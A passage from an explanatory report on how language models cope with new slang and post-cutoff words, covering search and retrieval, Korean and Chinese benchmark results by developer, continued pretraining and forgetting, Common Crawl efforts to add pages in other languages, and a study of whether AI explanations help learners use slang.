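Some failures may have occurred because the models ran few searches. They received five words at a time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ran fewer than two searches per batch, so it probably never looked up some of the words. A model may also skip the search if it already has a plausible but wrong reading, such as the one models gave for *naesegabul*.

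The test also favoured search, because Kim and colleagues had found these words in online text. Search cannot help with words that people use only in speech or private chats. Even when pages contain the word, they may not explain it. A model that finds only ordinary posts must infer the meaning from context, which helped GPT-4o only modestly with unknown Chinese buzzwords in the study by Huang and colleagues.

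Old words with new meanings cause a different problem. A search for the Chinese expression for "fish farming" will probably return pages about fish. Adding "slang" to the query might fix that, but the model must first detect that the writer may not mean fish.

### Retrieval for questions about customs

Developers can also build their own search over a chosen set of documents, a method called retrieval. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, did this for the multiple-choice questions about everyday customs in the SemEval competition. Their system scores each document against the question in two ways. One score, BM25, rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The other compares numerical representations of the two texts, so that "breakfast" can match "morning meal". The final score is

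score = (0.4 × BM25 + 0.6 × similarity) × (1 + b)

where *b* is 0.3 if the document mentions the region in the question and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is about breakfast in Ethiopia, and take some invented numbers. A general page about breakfast scores 0.5 on shared words and 0.7 on similarity, which gives 0.62. A page about Ethiopian food scores 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.52, but the bonus lifts it to about 0.68 and it moves ahead.

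The system puts the five top-ranked documents before the question, and Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, then chooses an answer. If the collection has nothing on a topic such as Ethiopian breakfasts, all five documents will be irrelevant. The system also gives a hotel advertisement that mentions Ethiopia the same bonus as a description of the food. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

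The paper concludes that retrieval made results more even across languages, but that accuracy remained low in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. It gives no scores for the same model with and without retrieval, so the size of the gain is unclear. The software that measured similarity was also trained mainly on English, so it probably assessed documents in those three languages poorly. Strong models also have little room to improve on the competition's multiple-choice questions, since GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on them without retrieval.

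### Models from local developers

A local developer may have better access to local text and more staff who notice what is missing from it. The Chinese results seem to support this, because Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 defined 68% of the expressions in *CNeo-Bench* and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 defined 51%. The Korean results suggest the opposite. The table shows the share of words from before each model's cutoff that the model defined exactly when given only the word. The last column covers only words whose parts do not reveal the meaning. Kim and colleagues split these into three subject groups of at most 49 to 83 words, so the column gives the lowest and highest group scores.

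| Model | Developer | All words (%) | Words that are hard to decode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 64.9 | 44 to 55 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | OpenAI | 57.5 | 27 to 37 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 51.2 | 14 to 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 40.8 | 5 to 8 |
| HCX-003 | Naver (Korea) | 35.1 | not reported |
| HCX-007 | Naver (Korea) | 33.8 | 6 to 15 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage (Korea) | 30.0 | 2 to 6 |
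| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 22.1 | 0 to 2 |

Gemini 3 Flash's lead over the Korean models is largest, relative to their scores, on words that are hard to decode, so its lead comes from words it learned in training, not just from skill at guessing. Google may have trained it on more Korean text, or the model may be larger and retain more of what it was trained on.

Model size is a plausible explanation for the Korean models' scores, although none of these companies publishes parameter counts. Smaller versions of the American models score about the same as the Korean ones. GPT-5.4 mini defined 32.1% of the words, even though its cutoff is eleven months later than GPT-5's, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defined 32.9%. If the Korean models are of similar size, their scores are about as expected.

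Of two open-weight models released a month apart, LG's EXAONE 3.0, a Korean model with 7.8 billion parameters, defined 22.5% of the words, while the Chinese model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, defined 12.0%. Among the Qwen3 models in *CNeo-Bench*, a lead of that size would take about six times as many parameters, though that benchmark uses a different test and language. On the choice test, Qwen2.5 was slightly ahead, at 73.3% to 71.5%. EXAONE's advantage was therefore in recall, which is consistent with its having been trained on better Korean text.

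That advantage did not carry over to later models from the same company. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, defined only 1.2% of the words when given no context but 29.2% when given an example sentence. Kim and colleagues counted "don't know" as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer when it had no context. They also ran it in a compressed form with extended reasoning off, which may have lowered its score.

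Naver's models show a similar pattern. HCX-003, released in January 2024, defined 35.1% of the words, compared with 22.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023. HCX-007, released eighteen months after HCX-003, did no better, while OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 51.2%. Owning a large platform is therefore not enough, since Naver has a search engine and blogs but did not come first. It may not have trained on text from its own platforms, or its models may have been too small to retain it.

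Model size helps reconcile the Chinese and Korean results. Some Chinese developers train very large models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which can combine local text with the capacity to store it. But local models don't always lead even on Chinese slang, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in *CIBuzzBench*. Users who want help with Korean slang therefore can't assume that a Korean model knows more of it.

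### Training an existing model on newer text

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers can instead resume pretraining on text published since the cutoff, a method called continued pretraining. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* on six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only text from FineWeb-Edu crawls made after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news.

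On questions about events after the original cutoff, five of the six models improved. The average gain was 0.043 in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and was averaged over the possible answers so that common ones don't dominate. OLMo2-7B gained the most, about 0.09. Five of the six also improved on events from before the cutoff, by 0.027 on average. Accuracy on thirteen general tests, in subjects such as science and common sense, stayed within 0.01 on average for every model.

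The extra training also caused a good deal of forgetting, which these averages don't show. The next table counts how many of each model's answers about newer events went from wrong to right after the training, and how many went from right to wrong.

| Model | True-or-false: newly right (%) | True-or-false: newly wrong (%) | Multiple-choice: newly right (%) | Multiple-choice: newly wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
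| OLMo2-7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Across 191 results from different models and settings, Öncel and colleagues found that the two rates rise together, roughly as

newly wrong = 0.60 × newly right + 0.025.

By this line, a model that corrects 20% of the answers would spoil about 14.5%, and the extra training helps overall only if it corrects more than about 6%. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link between corrected and spoiled answers to models storing facts in overlapping parameters, so that adding a new fact disturbs old ones.

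Guessing probably accounts for part of the loss too. A model that guesses blindly at true-or-false questions before and after the extra training will, on average, change a quarter of its answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong without learning or forgetting anything. The multiple-choice results, where a lucky guess is less likely, show much less loss after the cutoff.

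Old pages in the new crawls seem to limit the damage. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls had never appeared in an earlier one, so the models trained again on much of what they had already learned. In the work by Cheng and colleagues, however, the same overlap caused models to lag behind their stated cutoffs.

It is less certain that the models learned many new facts. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last of the training text, and five of the six models improved on those too, by 0.028 on average. They use this result to show that the models had not just memorised the source pages. But the training text can't have included reports of events that happened after it ended, so some of the gain must come from better background knowledge or better guessing. Neither would help much with a word like "mogging", whose meaning a model can't work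 out from the news.

Öncel and colleagues found that 6 billion tokens of the highest-rated text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly, and they recommend the smaller set. This saves a lot of computing when teaching a model news facts, but the stricter selection is probably a drawback for slang because FineWeb-Edu already contains little informal writing. A developer who wanted a model to keep up with slang would have to choose the new text differently, and nobody has yet tested the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

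Öncel and colleagues found that the gains survived assistant training in the two models they tested, although a further stage of that training slightly reduced them in Llama-3.1-8B. Models that had already been trained on the most text for their size tended to learn the least from additional text. This pattern comes from six small models, one of which doesn't fit it. If it holds for the largest models, they may gain less from such updates than OLMo2-7B did.

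### Adding missing websites to the crawl

Search and training both depend on text that someone has collected. In late 2024, Common Crawl started two projects to collect more text in languages other than English. In one, the Web Languages Project, volunteers list websites in their language, and the crawler starts from those sites and follows links to other pages. According to *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025), 67 people had made 266 contributions by September 2025, adding over 4,700 web addresses.

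Even in a crawl of about two billion pages, a few thousand new ones can make a difference for a small language. Māori had 0.0014% of the pages in the September 2025 crawl. In a crawl of 2.19 billion pages, that would be about 31,000. If volunteers found 100 new Māori websites and the crawler took 62 pages from each, the average for a domain, the language would gain 6,200 pages, or about 20%. The real gain would probably be lower, because the crawler takes fewer pages from small sites with few incoming links.

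A larger addition is under way for Arabic. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute donated 30,000 domains, and ten native speakers spent about four months rating each one from a sample of 20 articles. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how the organisation reduced the list to 18,200 by dropping domains that the raters or GPT-4o had rejected, that the raters considered low in quality, or that no longer contained Arabic.

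The crawler had recently visited 7,971 of the remaining domains but had missed about 10,200 in its last three crawls. At 62 pages each, the missed domains would add roughly 630,000 pages, or 4% to 5% more Arabic. Common Crawl expects an increase over time but has not reported one yet.

Two features of the list limit how much it can help with dialects. The domains come from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, so the list can bring back neglected sites but can't reveal any that the crawler never found. The raters looked for accurate and complete text, a standard that a forum in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic might not meet. Common Crawl could link only a quarter of the domains to a country, so it can't easily check whether the list covers the region evenly.

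The second project is about the language labels that determine whether a page ends up in the corpus for its language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language detectors on web text that more than 80 volunteers labelled by language, line by line. It finds that older tests, which mostly use clean text such as translated encyclopedia articles, overstate how well detectors work on web text in many languages. For many small languages, most of the available training text for detectors is religious, which makes it harder for them to recognise the language of a chat or a recipe.

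Dialects are hard to label even for people. Volunteers disagreed on how to label 2,043 lines, and in 1,218 of these the disagreement was between two kinds of Arabic, such as Modern Standard and Egyptian. The collection also started from pages that existing detectors had assigned to a language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore leaves out text those detectors miss, which may include much of the dialect and mixed-language writing for which better detectors are most needed.

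CommonLID measures the problem but doesn't add pages by itself. Common Crawl wants to use labels like CommonLID's to train a small classifier that would help its crawler choose pages in more languages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID Update* (2026) describes a public ranking of language detectors and a software package that developers can already use to pick a better detector.

### Do explanations help the people who ask?

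People who ask a chatbot about a slang word often want to use it as well as understand it. In *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Ki, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do both. They gave 234 fluent English speakers, whose first language was Spanish, German or Chinese, eight recent expressions, including "delulu", "crash out" and "reheat nachos" (to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album).

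Participants saw each expression in a social media post. One group got no other help. Three groups also got text from GPT-4.1, with one group getting a short definition, another a rewrite of the post in simpler English, and the third an explanation of the expression's meaning, tone and typical use. A fifth group got the full Merriam-Webster entry. Participants then used the expression in a message to an imagined American friend, and 144 native speakers rated the messages from 1 to 10.

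The AI explanation was the only kind of help that improved the messages on all four measures compared with no help. The dictionary entry improved two, whether the expression suited the context and whether the writer seemed to have understood it. The AI definition and the rewrite made no reliable difference. Average ratings for all groups were between 6 and 9, so none of the gains was large. Still, messages written with the AI explanation were not reliably worse than native speakers' own messages in correctness or fit with the context.

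The explanations were about 95 words long, while the dictionary entries averaged 412. Ki and colleagues think the entries were tiring to use because of their length, which would explain why the more accurate source helped less. The AI definitions were about 30 words long and gave no examples, so they offered little guidance on when to use an expression.

No kind of help made participants better at judging someone else's use of an expression. They rated two sample messages for each expression, and their ratings differed from native speakers' by 2.2 points on average, with no reliable difference between the groups. Participants could evidently copy a pattern from an explanation without learning its limits. Models have a similar difficulty with Chinese idioms, which they define more reliably than they judge in a sentence.

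The simplified rewrite also made participants more confident but did not reliably improve their messages. Feedback from a model might not correct this overconfidence, because when Ki and colleagues had a model rate the messages, it gave higher scores than the native speakers did.

The help can be wrong. GPT-4.1 defined "reheat nachos" only literally, as warming up a snack. One participant who received this definition wrote to the friend about a pizza that seemed to have gone through the oven twice, and the native speakers gave the message the lowest possible rating on two of three measures. Another participant wrote about the help with new words, "I cannot judge whether it is correct."

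Ki and colleagues' evidence on whether people notice wrong definitions comes from comments and individual messages. They did not set out to measure how often people notice, which would require giving some participants wrong definitions on purpose. It is still plausible that people miss these errors, since they mostly ask about words they don't know and so have little to check the answer against. The social media post gave participants one clue, but it was not always enough to spot a mistake.

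A search would probably have helped in this case, because Merriam-Webster had an entry with the right meaning. Ki and colleagues suggest that when no page explains a word, the model should state its uncertainty, for example by offering a possible meaning and saying that it is not sure. The user could then ask a friend before sending the message.
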